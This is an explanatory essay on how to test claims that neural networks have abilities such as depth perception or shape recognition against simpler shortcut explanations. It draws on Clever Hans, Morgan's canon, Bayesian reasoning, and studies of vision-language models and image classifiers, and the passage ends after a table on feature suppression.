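# Does the network really have the ability? Judging claims of high-level abilities in neural networks against lower-level explanations

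## Two kinds of explanation for what a network does

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Networks now describe photographs, answer questions about where things stand in a room and play board games, and people often credit them with matching abilities, such as perceiving depth or knowing the board. An *ability claim* is a statement that a network has a general capacity and that its answers come from that capacity. Such a claim usually has a *lower-level rival*, a simpler process that would produce the same answers without the ability. Psychologists faced the same problem with animals long before, and they use the case of a horse as their standard cautionary example.

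### Clever Hans

In 1904, crowds gathered in a Berlin courtyard to watch a horse named Hans answer questions. People asked him for a sum, a date or the number on a card, and he tapped out the answer with his right foot. He also answered strangers while his owner, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, was away, which was evidence against fraud. In September, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew the usual signals, reported that it had found no trick.

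*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the experiments that explained the horse's correct answers. Pfungst ran them with the psychologist Carl Stumpf, and first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. He showed Hans cards with numerals on them, held so that nobody else could see them. Hans tapped the right number on 8% of these 49 trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 out of 31 right, but 29 out of 31 when the men repeated the test with sums whose totals they knew.

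This test was fair because Hans could have passed it. If he had answered correctly when nobody in the courtyard knew the answer, the inquiry would have ended in von Osten's favour. Pfungst also alternated the two kinds of trial, which made it hard to blame the failures on a tired or uncooperative horse.

Next he varied whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans was right on 89% of 56 trials with the questioner in view, but on only 6% of 35 trials when he wore large blinders and the questioner was certainly out of view. On another 11 trials, nobody could be sure whether Hans had managed to peek. He didn't need sound, since he could answer correctly even when the questioner stayed silent throughout, including while "asking". Hans was responding to small head movements. After putting a question, people bent their heads slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number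 they had in mind, they jerked their heads up almost invisibly, and Hans stopped. They didn't know they were doing it, and some refused to believe it afterwards.

Pfungst then made Hans fail by suppressing the movement, and got whatever number he liked by making it on purpose. He had also used stopwatches to time the questioners' head movements and Hans's taps, to check that the jerk came before the horse stopped. The timings supported this for two questioners but were rather messy for von Osten, so the deliberate control is stronger evidence.

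Hans could not count, but that alone does not explain the 98%. He could pick up movements that a circus manager had looked for and missed, and Pfungst concluded that the horse perceived movement far better than the average man. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* and points out that reading people is more useful to a horse than counting. She complains that AI researchers seldom do as Pfungst did and think of another strategy that would produce the same behaviour, then design a control experiment to test for it.

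### What a network is, and three ways to test one

A network consists of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a numerical weight. It takes in a picture or a sentence as numbers, which the units multiply and add to produce an output. *Training* sets the weights. They start out random, and after each prediction the training program adjusts them slightly so that the output would have been closer to the right one. For large language models, the networks behind chatbots, this goes on for billions of steps, as Millière and Buckner explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). Because nobody writes the resulting procedure, someone can build a network and watch it answer correctly without knowing how it does so.

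The oldest way to test a network is to choose inputs carefully and observe the outputs. Researchers can also study its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally for a given input, whereas Pfungst could only observe the horse from the outside. One method is to train a *probe*, a small separate model trained to predict some property, such as which object is nearer, from the activations alone. Another is to make an *intervention*, which means deliberately changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts.

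### Another level, or another process

People use "it only multiplies matrices" and "it only compares pixel widths" almost interchangeably to play down what a network does. They should not, because only the remark about pixel widths competes with a claim that the network has an ability.

Most of a network's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. That would be just as true of a network that judged depth perfectly. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner call the inference from "it is only arithmetic" to "it lacks the capacity" the Redescription Fallacy. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it is a collection of neurons firing. They accept that a critic could make the case by showing that nothing fitting the lower-level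 description could have the capacity, but this takes more than calling the network "only" arithmetic.

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard account of how several descriptions can be true of one thing. He distinguished the problem a system solves (the computational level), the representations and steps it uses (the algorithmic level) and the physical parts that carry out those steps (the implementation level). A supermarket cash register, for example, adds numbers. It does so by representing them in decimal, starting with the last digit and carrying when a column reaches ten, and its parts may be cogs or silicon (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024). Discovering the cogs would not show that the register doesn't add. The levels must be consistent, and knowing one narrows down what can be happening at the others, but they are not competing explanations. *Levels of Analysis for Large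 Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the same scheme to networks. The three levels are then the task the network is trained on, the procedure it has learned, and the weights and units that carry out that procedure.

"It just predicts the next word" is a slightly harder case. Large language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), so the phrase describes what training rewards. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, objects that reducing the models to this understates them, and as a put-down the phrase fails for the same reason as the one about matrices. But a description at one level can be useful if somebody draws a prediction from it. Ku and colleagues recount the prediction that a system shaped by next-token prediction should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness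 ought not to matter. GPT-4, by now an old model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing. Used this way, the phrase does more than redescribe the model, because it gives a hypothesis about errors that could have been wrong.

"It compares pixel widths" is a hypothesis of this kind from the start. In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) asked models whether a cube would fit through the gap between two other objects. In one picture the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap is only 60, but the cube would fit easily because it looks bigger from being nearer the camera. Comparing widths in the picture and working out the layout of the scene are both ways of producing an answer, but only the second gets this case right.

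Suppose someone shows a model a photograph of a living room and asks which is nearer, the mug or the sofa. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026) uses this example for systems that take a picture and a question and reply in words. The ability claim is that the model judges depth. The obvious rival explanations are that it picks the object that looks larger or the one that sits lower in the frame, since nearer things tend to do both. Each of these cues is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the usual data but is not what the test's designers want to measure. *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the farther object was the higher one in 80.9% of the depth questions in one popular benchmark, and clearly the lower one in only 10.7%, so a model that relied on height in the frame would usually be right.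 A good total score is therefore little evidence of which process produced it. More useful are the *cue conflicts*, the questions on which the shortcut and the ability lead to different answers.

| Account of the model | Cue agrees with true depth | Cue points to the wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| It judges depth | right | right |
| It picks the object lower in the picture | right | wrong |
| It multiplies matrices | no prediction | no prediction |

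Zou and Marttinen built computer-rendered scenes of both kinds. Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model, named the nearer object 94.4% of the time when the cues agreed with the true depth. When height in the picture pointed the wrong way, it was right 42.8% of the time, slightly below chance. A model that used only height would have scored close to zero, so Qwen3-VL-8B seems to rely heavily on height but also use other information. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, another open model, scored 7.4%, much closer to the result expected from using height alone.

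Qwen3-VL-8B's activations contain depth information that its answers alone would not reveal. On the same kind of conflict scene, a probe that compared the two objects' activations picked the nearer object 99.0% of the time. A probe can show that information is present, but, as Dan also notes, not whether the network uses it. To test this, Zou and Marttinen pushed the two objects' activations further apart, in the order the probe had already read from them, without supplying the true answer. Accuracy on the conflict scenes rose from 42.8% to 71.4%. In this model, then, the depth information can change the answer, but the cue ordinarily outweighs it. The same edit raised Gemma-4-12B's accuracy only from 34.0% to 37.6%, so the finding does not carry over to every network.

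The rival explanation predicted particular errors, and the experimenters looked for them. They didn't have to decide whether simpler explanations deserve preference in general, as C. Lloyd Morgan proposed for animals in 1894 (Morgan's canon).

### Competence and performance

Whether Qwen3-VL-8B has the ability to tell which object is nearer depends on the distinction between competence and performance. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965, and Firestone (2020) applied it to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. People who say "I swimmed yesterday" usually know how to conjugate "swim". That knowledge is their competence, and what they actually said is their performance.

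Because "knowing" is a loaded word to apply to a network, Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance and competence without it. *Performance* is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. *Competence* is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A system can have competence without performing well, or perform well without competence. For example, a student who knows the material may panic in an exam and do badly, while one who cheats may do well without knowing it. Hans, like the cheating student, performed well without the competence, though he did not intend to cheat.

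Millière and Rathkopf observe that people who study language models apply the distinction almost entirely in one direction. These researchers readily suspect that a model can succeed without having the ability being tested, but are slow to suspect that it can fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf think the motive, to avoid repeating von Osten's mistake, is respectable but doesn't justify the asymmetry. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) names both errors. Anthropomorphism is reading human traits into a machine too easily, while anthropodenial, a term from the primatologist Frans de Waal, includes missing a capacity because it doesn't appear in a human form.

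An *auxiliary factor* is anything outside the ability being tested that makes a capable system fail. One example is the format of the answer. A language model may do worse when asked which of two sentences is better English than when we check which sentence it assigns the higher probability, because stating a verdict about grammar is an extra task on top of tracking grammar. Another is a limit on computing steps. Some models fail a problem when they must answer at once but solve it when they can write out intermediate steps. A third is how software splits text before it enters the network. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives the example of sums with very large numbers, where language models make mistakes partly because the digits are split into awkward chunks. Splitting them from right to left instead can improve the results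 considerably.

Millière and Rathkopf also count interference, in which a network has learned a sound mechanism but another process inside it disrupts it. Qwen3-VL-8B might be an example, with its processing of height in the picture interfering with its processing of depth. However, this reading stretches "ideal conditions" to include a researcher editing the activations. A more cautious description is that the model has the information the ability needs but does not reliably use it.

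Appealing to auxiliary factors can explain away any failure. When Hans answered that two times two was five, von Osten blamed stubbornness. The remedy is to test the excuse as a hypothesis by removing the supposed obstacle and seeing whether the ability appears. Firestone gives an example of each outcome. Babies drop their toys as if they did not understand gravity, but this may only reflect poor motor control. When psychologists let them just watch, they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one resting on a surface. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which is much better evidence against the ability than a failure to speak.

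## Should the simpler explanation be preferred?

When an experimenter has no test that separates an ability from its lower-level rival, or has not run it yet, many psychologists who study animals follow a rule that the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan published in 1894. Under *Morgan's canon*, nobody should explain an action by "a higher psychical faculty" if one "which stands lower in the psychological scale" would account for it. Morgan did not think that lower explanations were simpler, and it is hard to say what "simpler" means for a network, so simplicity is a doubtful reason to apply the same rule to networks and assume a shortcut until somebody proves otherwise.

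### What Morgan meant

One of Morgan's examples was his own dog, which opened a gate by lifting the latch with its head. His contemporaries tended to credit such a dog with reason, meaning some understanding of how latches work. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the dog first lifted the latch by accident, and escaping this way became a habit.

Morgan expected readers to object that he was overlooking the simplest explanation, and he more or less agreed. It is simpler to suppose that the dog thought the problem through, as a person would, than to trace a habit back through a series of accidents. An earthquake would also be a simpler explanation of the Grand Canyon than a river wearing away rock over ages. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* (Thomas, 1998) quotes his reply that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth".

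Morgan's own reason for the canon was evolutionary. Higher faculties grow out of lower ones, so some species will have only the lower, and he wanted good evidence before assuming that a species had the higher. He said we readily explain our neighbours' behaviour by higher motives because we already have good grounds for thinking that they have both higher and lower faculties. In an addition of 1903, which *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* quotes, he allowed explanations that use a higher process whenever there is "independent evidence" that the animal has it. A probe or an intervention might supply such evidence about a network, so even a strict follower of Morgan has a reason to examine its internal workings.

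Later psychologists mostly remembered Morgan's canon as a different rule. Thomas (2019), in *Morgan's Canon*, reports checking 32 textbooks on the history of psychology published between 1991 and 2005. Eighteen presented the canon as a preference for simple explanations, and only three gave a generally accurate account.

### Simpler in what respect?

Anyone who reads the canon as a preference for simplicity has to say what they are counting. Some count the mental processes that an explanation attributes to the animal, and others count the changes that evolution must have made. Many psychologists instead rank processes, putting associative learning below reasoning. Associative learning means learning links between events, or between an action and its result, as when a dog salivates at a bell that has often rung before meals. Still others drop simplicity and treat the canon as a guard against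 anthropomorphism, although Morgan himself thought that psychologists could only understand animals by analogy with their own minds.

The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that these readings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same animal. Suppose chimpanzees and humans respond to a problem in the same way, and humans solve it by reasoning about causes. If we prefer the explanation with the fewest processes, we should say that chimpanzees use only associative learning, which they have anyway. But then evolution must have produced different mechanisms for similar behaviour in two closely related species. If their common ancestor already reasoned about causes, a single evolutionary change explains both. Preferring the fewest evolutionary changes thus favours the view that chimpanzees have causal reasoning as well as associative learning. A guard against anthropomorphism would again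 favour associative learning alone.

In *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, Voudouris collects nine definitions of cognitive simplicity from the literature and finds that they contradict one another. One of his examples is a 2020 report by three biologists that two puffins, one in Wales and one in Iceland, seemed to have scratched themselves with sticks. The biologists proposed that the puffins were using tools. Critics thought a simpler explanation was that the birds were playing with the sticks, or carrying them to a nest, and scratched themselves by accident. Tool use is rare among animals, so the critics were right under a definition that treats rarer abilities as less simple. But puffins already select materials and build nests, which takes fine control and some sense of what a material is good for. Under a definition based on what the species can already do, tool use might not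 require any new abilities.

### Arguments for the canon

Philosophers have generally thought that Morgan's own argument for his canon was fatally flawed. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) disagree in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*. They trace the argument to the assumptions that an organism with a higher faculty must also have a lower one and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. Their main aim is to work out where the argument fits in Morgan's wider theory, and they leave the defence of the canon itself to others.

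If the first assumption is true, at least as many species have the lower faculty as the higher one. If the second is also true, a behaviour that the lower faculty already produces cannot be what made the higher one useful, so observing that behaviour is poor evidence that the higher one evolved. This is a reasonable argument for starting out sceptical, but it depends heavily on biology.

The philosopher Adrian Currie similarly reads the canon as a preference for traits that are ancient or evolve easily, because we should expect to find those in many species. But it is hard to tell how common a process is. If psychologists credit associative learning whenever it could explain the data, they will record it in many species, and its apparent frequency will partly reflect their rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* attributes this charge of circularity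 to the philosopher Irina Mikhalevich.

A more modest defence of the canon is that psychologists may be too quick to see minds. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of three moving shapes, and almost everyone described the shapes in human terms, such as fighting or chasing one another. If people see minds this easily, it might help to put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the higher explanation. This version of the canon requires psychologists to rule out the lower explanation before accepting a higher one, but doesn't require them to believe the lower one.

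### Arguments against it

Fitzpatrick's *Against Morgan's Canon* shows that people differ widely on how much the canon demands. Some early twentieth-century behaviourists took it to forbid explaining animal behaviour by thoughts or any other inner states. Fitzpatrick replies that this prejudges whether animals have such states, which has to be investigated. Under the most common wording today, the lower-level explanation is the default whenever the data fit both it and a higher-level one. But a psychologist need not choose between them in that case, and can say that nobody knows yet which is correct.

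Jays and other birds of the crow family hide food and come back for it later, and their searches depend on what they hid and where. In 2023 Brea, Clayton and Gerstner wrote two computer models of this behaviour. In one, the simulated bird compares its situation with a stored list of earlier retrievals before it decides whether to hide food in a place. In the other, it has no such list, only preferences for places, which rise after a successful retrieval and fall after a failed one. Voudouris reports that both models can account for the results of 28 experiments. A psychologist who treats the lower-level explanation as the default would conclude that the birds do not relive past events, even though the experiments had not settled the question.

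The burden-of-proof version avoids this, and Fitzpatrick agrees that it initially seems reasonable. But he objects that it demands evidence only from those who favour the higher-level explanation. Psychologists once assumed, also without direct evidence, that conditioning explained all animal behaviour. He also thinks that a habit of settling for the lowest-level explanation would have prevented some discoveries. Karl von Frisch took decades to establish that honeybees communicate the location of food by dancing, and throughout that time he could have settled for the lower-level explanation that the bees followed the scent of returning foragers.

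Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with a symmetrical rule he calls Evidentialism, under which we should endorse an explanation only if the evidence favours it over the alternatives, whether higher or lower. Background knowledge counts as evidence, so he can agree that fruit flies, with their tiny brains, probably cannot think about their own thinking. But he objects to applying the same scepticism to every species, including those most closely related to us.

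Guarding against an inflated view of animals or machines does not correct an inflated view of humans. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, calls this bias *anthropofabulation*. People take a flattering picture of human thought from introspection or tradition and rate others lower for falling short of it. For example, comparative psychologists have tested children on a familiar person's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, then compared the results.

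Buckner thinks critics miscount when they complain, as they often do, that networks need enormous numbers of examples while a person can learn from one. Ten minutes with a new toy gives an infant views of it from many angles, and the brain replays experiences during sleep, so a fair count might run to tens of thousands of examples. Adults who learn an unfamiliar handwritten character from a single example have had years of practice with other characters. Comparisons should also account for the shortcuts people use. People judge distance partly by height in the visual field, so a network that uses this cue isn't doing something no human does. The important question is whether the network can override the cue when other information contradicts it.

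Buckner still recommends the canon for studying machines, alongside David Hume's rule that similar behaviour in humans and animals calls for a similar explanation.

These disputes are partly about how working psychologists use the canon, and until recently few people had asked them. In 2025 Voudouris, Farrar and colleagues published a survey of over 200 comparative psychologists about the canon and the line between association and cognition. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which describes the survey as a qualitative study, highlights the finding that the scientists did not appear to think the canon draws that line, although much of the literature says it does. Such a survey is good evidence of how researchers understand the canon, but weaker evidence of how it affects the conclusions they publish.

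In an earlier survey, *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, over 70% of the researchers agreed, somewhat or strongly, that the canon is important for interpreting experiments. Many who commented called it ambiguous or warned against applying it blindly. Most of its defenders were defending a particular idea they associated with it, such as parsimony, so the researchers who agreed it was important may have had different ideas in mind.

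### The canon as a prior

The disagreement is easier to follow in terms of probability. A *prior* is how probable somebody thinks a hypothesis is before seeing a test result. Bayes' rule gives the effect that the result should have, and is simplest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the network has the ability, divided by the probability of the same result if it uses the shortcut.

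Suppose that, before any testing, someone puts the odds that a model judges depth, rather than picking the object lower in the picture, at 1 to 4. The model is then tested on an ordinary photograph in which the nearer object is also the lower one. Under either hypothesis, it has a 95% chance of answering correctly, so the likelihood ratio for a correct answer is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1. The model answers correctly, and the odds stay at 1 to 4, as they would after a thousand such photographs.

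The next item is a cue conflict, on which the network has a 90% chance of success if it has the ability and a 10% chance if it uses the shortcut. A right answer multiplies the odds in favour of the ability by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, making them 9 to 4, while a wrong answer would divide them by 9. A second, independent success makes the odds 81 to 4, or about 20 to 1.

Followers of the canon can express their caution by starting from lower odds. In the table, each success on a cue conflict multiplies the odds by 9, whatever the starting odds.

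| Prior odds for the ability | After 2 successes | After 4 successes | After 6 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 20 to 1 | 1,640 to 1 | 133,000 to 1 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 12 | 6.6 to 1 | 531 to 1 |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 12,300 | 1 to 152 | 1 to 1.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 for the ability still favours the shortcut after two successes but favours the ability by the fourth. If good conflict items are easy to get, a few more of them will overcome even a very sceptical prior, and people who disagreed at the start will end up close together. If the items are scarce, as they often are with animals, the prior may determine the conclusion. No evidence can move a prior of zero, which is what the behaviourists' ban on inner states amounts to.

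If the two models of the hoarding birds fit the 28 experiments about equally well, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and anyone who chooses between them is relying on a prior. They might have good reasons for that prior, but they need to give them. Sober holds that appeals to parsimony in science generally work this way. A simpler hypothesis is more plausible only given background assumptions about the particular problem, and the assumptions that justify the preference in one field may be unrelated to those that justify it in another. If he is right, an argument from simplicity is incomplete until someone states those assumptions.

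The arithmetic can also mislead if the successes are not independent. A second picture that differs from the first only in its wallpaper adds very little evidence. A conflict item may also rule out one shortcut but not another. If the nearer object is higher in the picture but looks larger, a model that relies on size will still answer correctly without judging depth.

A more serious problem is that the ratio compares only the hypotheses that somebody thought of. Suppose a model gets 43 of 100 conflict items right, roughly the rate Zou and Marttinen found for Qwen3-VL-8B on scenes where height was misleading. There are 14 more failures than successes, and with the invented numbers above, each extra failure multiplies the odds in favour of the shortcut by 9, for a total factor of about 23 trillion. Yet the shortcut hypothesis predicted only about 10 right answers. Neither hypothesis describes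 this model well, and a third, that it combines height with other information, does much better. The fit of the winning hypothesis is therefore worth checking before anyone relies on the odds.

### What is simple for a network?

Morgan's evolutionary argument does not carry over very well to setting a prior for a network. There is no general reason to think that every network that can judge depth also has the shortcut of picking the lower object. The assumption about new advantages has a closer counterpart in training, which changes the weights to reduce errors. If a shortcut already gets nearly every training example right, there is little error left to correct. But how often the shortcut works depends on the training examples, which people can inspect and change.

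Counting a network's parts doesn't show which explanation is simpler. Two networks of the same design have the same number of weights and do much the same arithmetic for each answer, even if one has learned a shortcut and the other a general rule. Any difference in simplicity has to be in the procedures they have learned.

The higher-level explanation is sometimes the shorter one. For example, a table of answers for adding two whole numbers from 0 to 99 needs 10,000 entries, whereas the carrying rule that children learn takes a few lines and also works for larger numbers. If "higher" means understanding addition and "lower" means looking up answers, the higher process is simpler to describe. For judging depth, the lower process is simpler, since it needs only the rule "pick the lower object".

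Primatologists faced this problem when they asked whether chimpanzees have a *theory of mind*, an understanding that others have mental states. In 2006 Michael Tomasello and Josep Call compared the idea that they do with the proposal that they merely learn rules about behaviour. They wrote that both could explain the experiments, but the second needed a separate rule for each result. Fletcher and Carruthers added in 2013 that supporters of the second proposal could "predict" a new finding only after somebody had made it, by inventing another rule.

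If a theory's supporters keep adding rules after the fact, that is a good reason to distrust the theory, but a weaker reason to think that the animal or network lacks those rules. A large network can hold thousands of rules, and researchers studying networks trained on moves from the board game Othello have had to take seriously the possibility that many narrow heuristics together produce the behavior that one general rule would. Such a theory becomes testable once its supporters write the rules down in advance and say where the rules should fail.

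Training can favour either outcome, depending on the examples and the training method. In the depth benchmark that Min and colleagues examined, the farther object was usually, but not always, the higher one. If an engineer trained a network on pictures with the same mix, judging depth by height would remove most of its errors. The rule would still produce errors on the remaining pictures, and the engineer could add more of them until it was hardly worth learning. Buckner mentions that engineers also "regularise" training, adjusting it to keep networks from fitting accidental patterns in the examples. So knowing that a system is a neural network is not enough to determine which kind of procedure it has learned.

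Psychologists who treat association as the default explanation for animals might think it an even safer default for neural networks, because networks learn by small corrections from a great many examples. Rothschild (2026) makes the best case for the resemblance between network learning and animal association in *The New Associationism*. He argues that most of the famous successes of deep learning, including language models and game-playing systems, depend on this one way of learning. An influential theory of conditioning in animals describes learning in nearly the same form. Critics used to argue that such learning could never produce structured thinking, but Rothschild thinks that argument is no longer plausible.

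Rothschild calls the vindication of associationism modest. The designs of successful networks go well beyond what the associationists had in mind. An image-recognition network, for example, may have a built-in constraint that makes it process every small area of the picture in the same way. He also leaves open how much built-in structure human learning needs, and whether AI systems are good models of it.

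His distinction between training and its product matters more for the choice between an ability and a shortcut. He writes that what associationist training produces "is not itself associationist". The same gradual correction of errors could give one network a rule about height in the picture and another a procedure for working out the layout of the scene. Both networks would have learned by association, so learning that way cannot be a reason to prefer the shortcut. Even for animals, the default to associative explanations is less secure than it looks. Fitzpatrick cites the psychologist Randy Gallistel, who has long argued that traditional models of association cannot explain the results of standard conditioning experiments.

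Voudouris would use simplicity to think up hypotheses but not to choose between them. Asking for the least an animal would need to behave as it did is a good way to find rival explanations, even if nobody can define "least" consistently. It led the critics of the puffin report to propose play, nest-building and courtship display. For a vision model, it might suggest cues other than height and apparent size, for example where such objects usually stand in photographs.

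## Image classifiers: do they recognise objects by shape or by texture?

An image classifier names what is in a photograph, usually by choosing from a fixed list of categories. Many classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a collection of millions of hand-labelled photographs. Some now label ordinary photographs as accurately as people do, which could suggest that they also recognise objects as people do, mainly by shape. The lower-level explanation is that they match patches of texture, such as fur or feathers, or rely on the background or a stray mark in the picture.

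In the 2010s the standard design for this task was the convolutional neural network (CNN), which processes a picture in layers. The usual account of CNNs, which favoured the ability claim, was that early layers detect edges, later ones combine the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last ones recognise the whole car. But CNNs could still classify pictures after researchers destroyed the overall shapes in them, and they did badly on sketches, which keep the shapes but have no texture.

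### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested the two explanations against each other in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They first tried silhouettes and line drawings, and four CNNs did much worse than people at recognising them. But the networks had never seen such pictures in training, so unfamiliarity might have caused the failures. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made hybrid images that looked more like photographs.

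The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures, such as an elephant's skin, from 16 everyday categories. They kept only pictures that all four networks classified correctly, so that a strange answer to a combined image could not come from failing to recognise the originals. They then used a technique called style transfer to repaint the objects in the surface patterns of the textures, which produced 1,280 hybrids. One had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, had given "tabby cat" a probability of 71% for the original photograph. For the hybrid, its top answer was "Indian elephant", at 64%, followed by a lemur and a black swan.

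People saw each hybrid for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture and told them that there was no right answer. Geirhos and colleagues scored people and networks by their *shape bias*:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network assigns 1,000 hybrids to categories, choosing the shape's category for 110, the texture's category for 390 and another category for 500. Shape bias counts only the first two groups, so it is 110 / (110 + 390), or 22%. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%.

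To test whether CNNs could learn to recognise objects by shape, the researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the category but the outline usually still did. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Its design was unchanged, so the earlier low shape bias must have come largely from the training pictures.

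A further test suggests why ordinary ImageNet pictures had not taught the network to prefer shape. Geirhos and colleagues trained a version of ResNet-50 that could only use patches 9 pixels wide, far too small to contain the outline of a cat. On ordinary pictures, the right label was among its top five answers 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the full network. On repainted pictures, the figures were 10.0% and 79.0%. A network can therefore label most ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, by this top-five measure, from small patches without using the object's overall shape.

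Training on repainted pictures also made the network more accurate on almost every kind of distorted image tested, apart from blurred ones. A version trained on both repainted and ordinary pictures, and then again on ordinary ones alone, was slightly more accurate than the standard network on ordinary photographs.

### Recognising the mark instead of the object

Classifiers can also rely on cues that, unlike texture, are not part of the object. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe a classifier that recognised horses partly by a text label in the corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its training collection carried a label naming their source, and nobody had noticed. Lapuschkin and colleagues call such a system a "Clever Hans" predictor, after the horse of that name.

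They found the tag with a method that starts from the classifier's score for "horse" and works backwards, giving each pixel a share of it. The heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, over the tag. They then tested whether the classifier relied on the tag, much as Pfungst had done with the head movements. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the score for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

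This classifier used an older statistical method called Fisher vectors, not a neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran the same checks on a deep network. Its heatmap fell on the horse and rider, and its answer barely changed when the tag was removed. Both systems had scored very well on the benchmark.

The network had a flaw of its own. It needed square pictures, so the software padded the borders of any that were not square. In photographs of aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they looked through heatmaps by hand, and found it only when a program sorted the heatmaps into groups. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers.

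These classifiers learned from pictures with category labels. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues found similar problems in models that learn without labels (*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, 2024; published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, 2025). Engineers often build other classifiers on these models' internal representations, so one flaw can spread to many systems.

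Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 detector on top of PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images. They combined chest X-rays from an older hospital collection, which contained no COVID cases, with a newer and more varied collection that did. The detector's overall accuracy, weighted equally between patients with and without COVID, was 88.6%, but within the newer collection it wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-negative scans. The researchers found that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID scans as similar because of text printed on both of them.

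They also found that CLIP, a general model trained to match pictures with captions, used a logo in the corner as evidence that two pictures of garbage trucks were alike. A classifier built on CLIP identified eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy. When the researchers put the logo on every picture, so that it could no longer help tell the trucks apart, accuracy fell to 80.5%. The classifier therefore relied on the logo for some of its right answers, but not for most of them.

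### Preferring texture and relying on it

The texture explanation should be tested as hard as the claim that networks recognise shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out flaws in the experiment with hybrid pictures. Style transfer carries over more than texture, so a "chair texture" can include recognisable pieces of chair. It also covers the background as well as the object, so the texture takes up more of the picture than the object's shape does. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), masking the texture around the object raised the networks' shape bias without changing the object's shape, which supports the complaint about backgrounds.

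Another objection would apply even to perfect hybrids. They show which cue a network prefers when two cues disagree, but not how much it relies on either one, meaning how much accuracy it would lose without that cue. A driver may follow the satnav whenever it contradicts the road signs, yet get home easily by the signs when the satnav is off. Similarly, a network might call a cat with elephant skin an elephant and still recognise ordinary cats without using their fur. Nor can that answer be counted as an error, because the hybrid has no correct label, unlike the depth scenes in which height was misleading.

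Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed one kind of feature at a time in 800 ordinary photographs. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up the shapes of parts, which they call local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered pictures. The table gives the percentage of their original accuracy that they kept.

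| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP (transformer version) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

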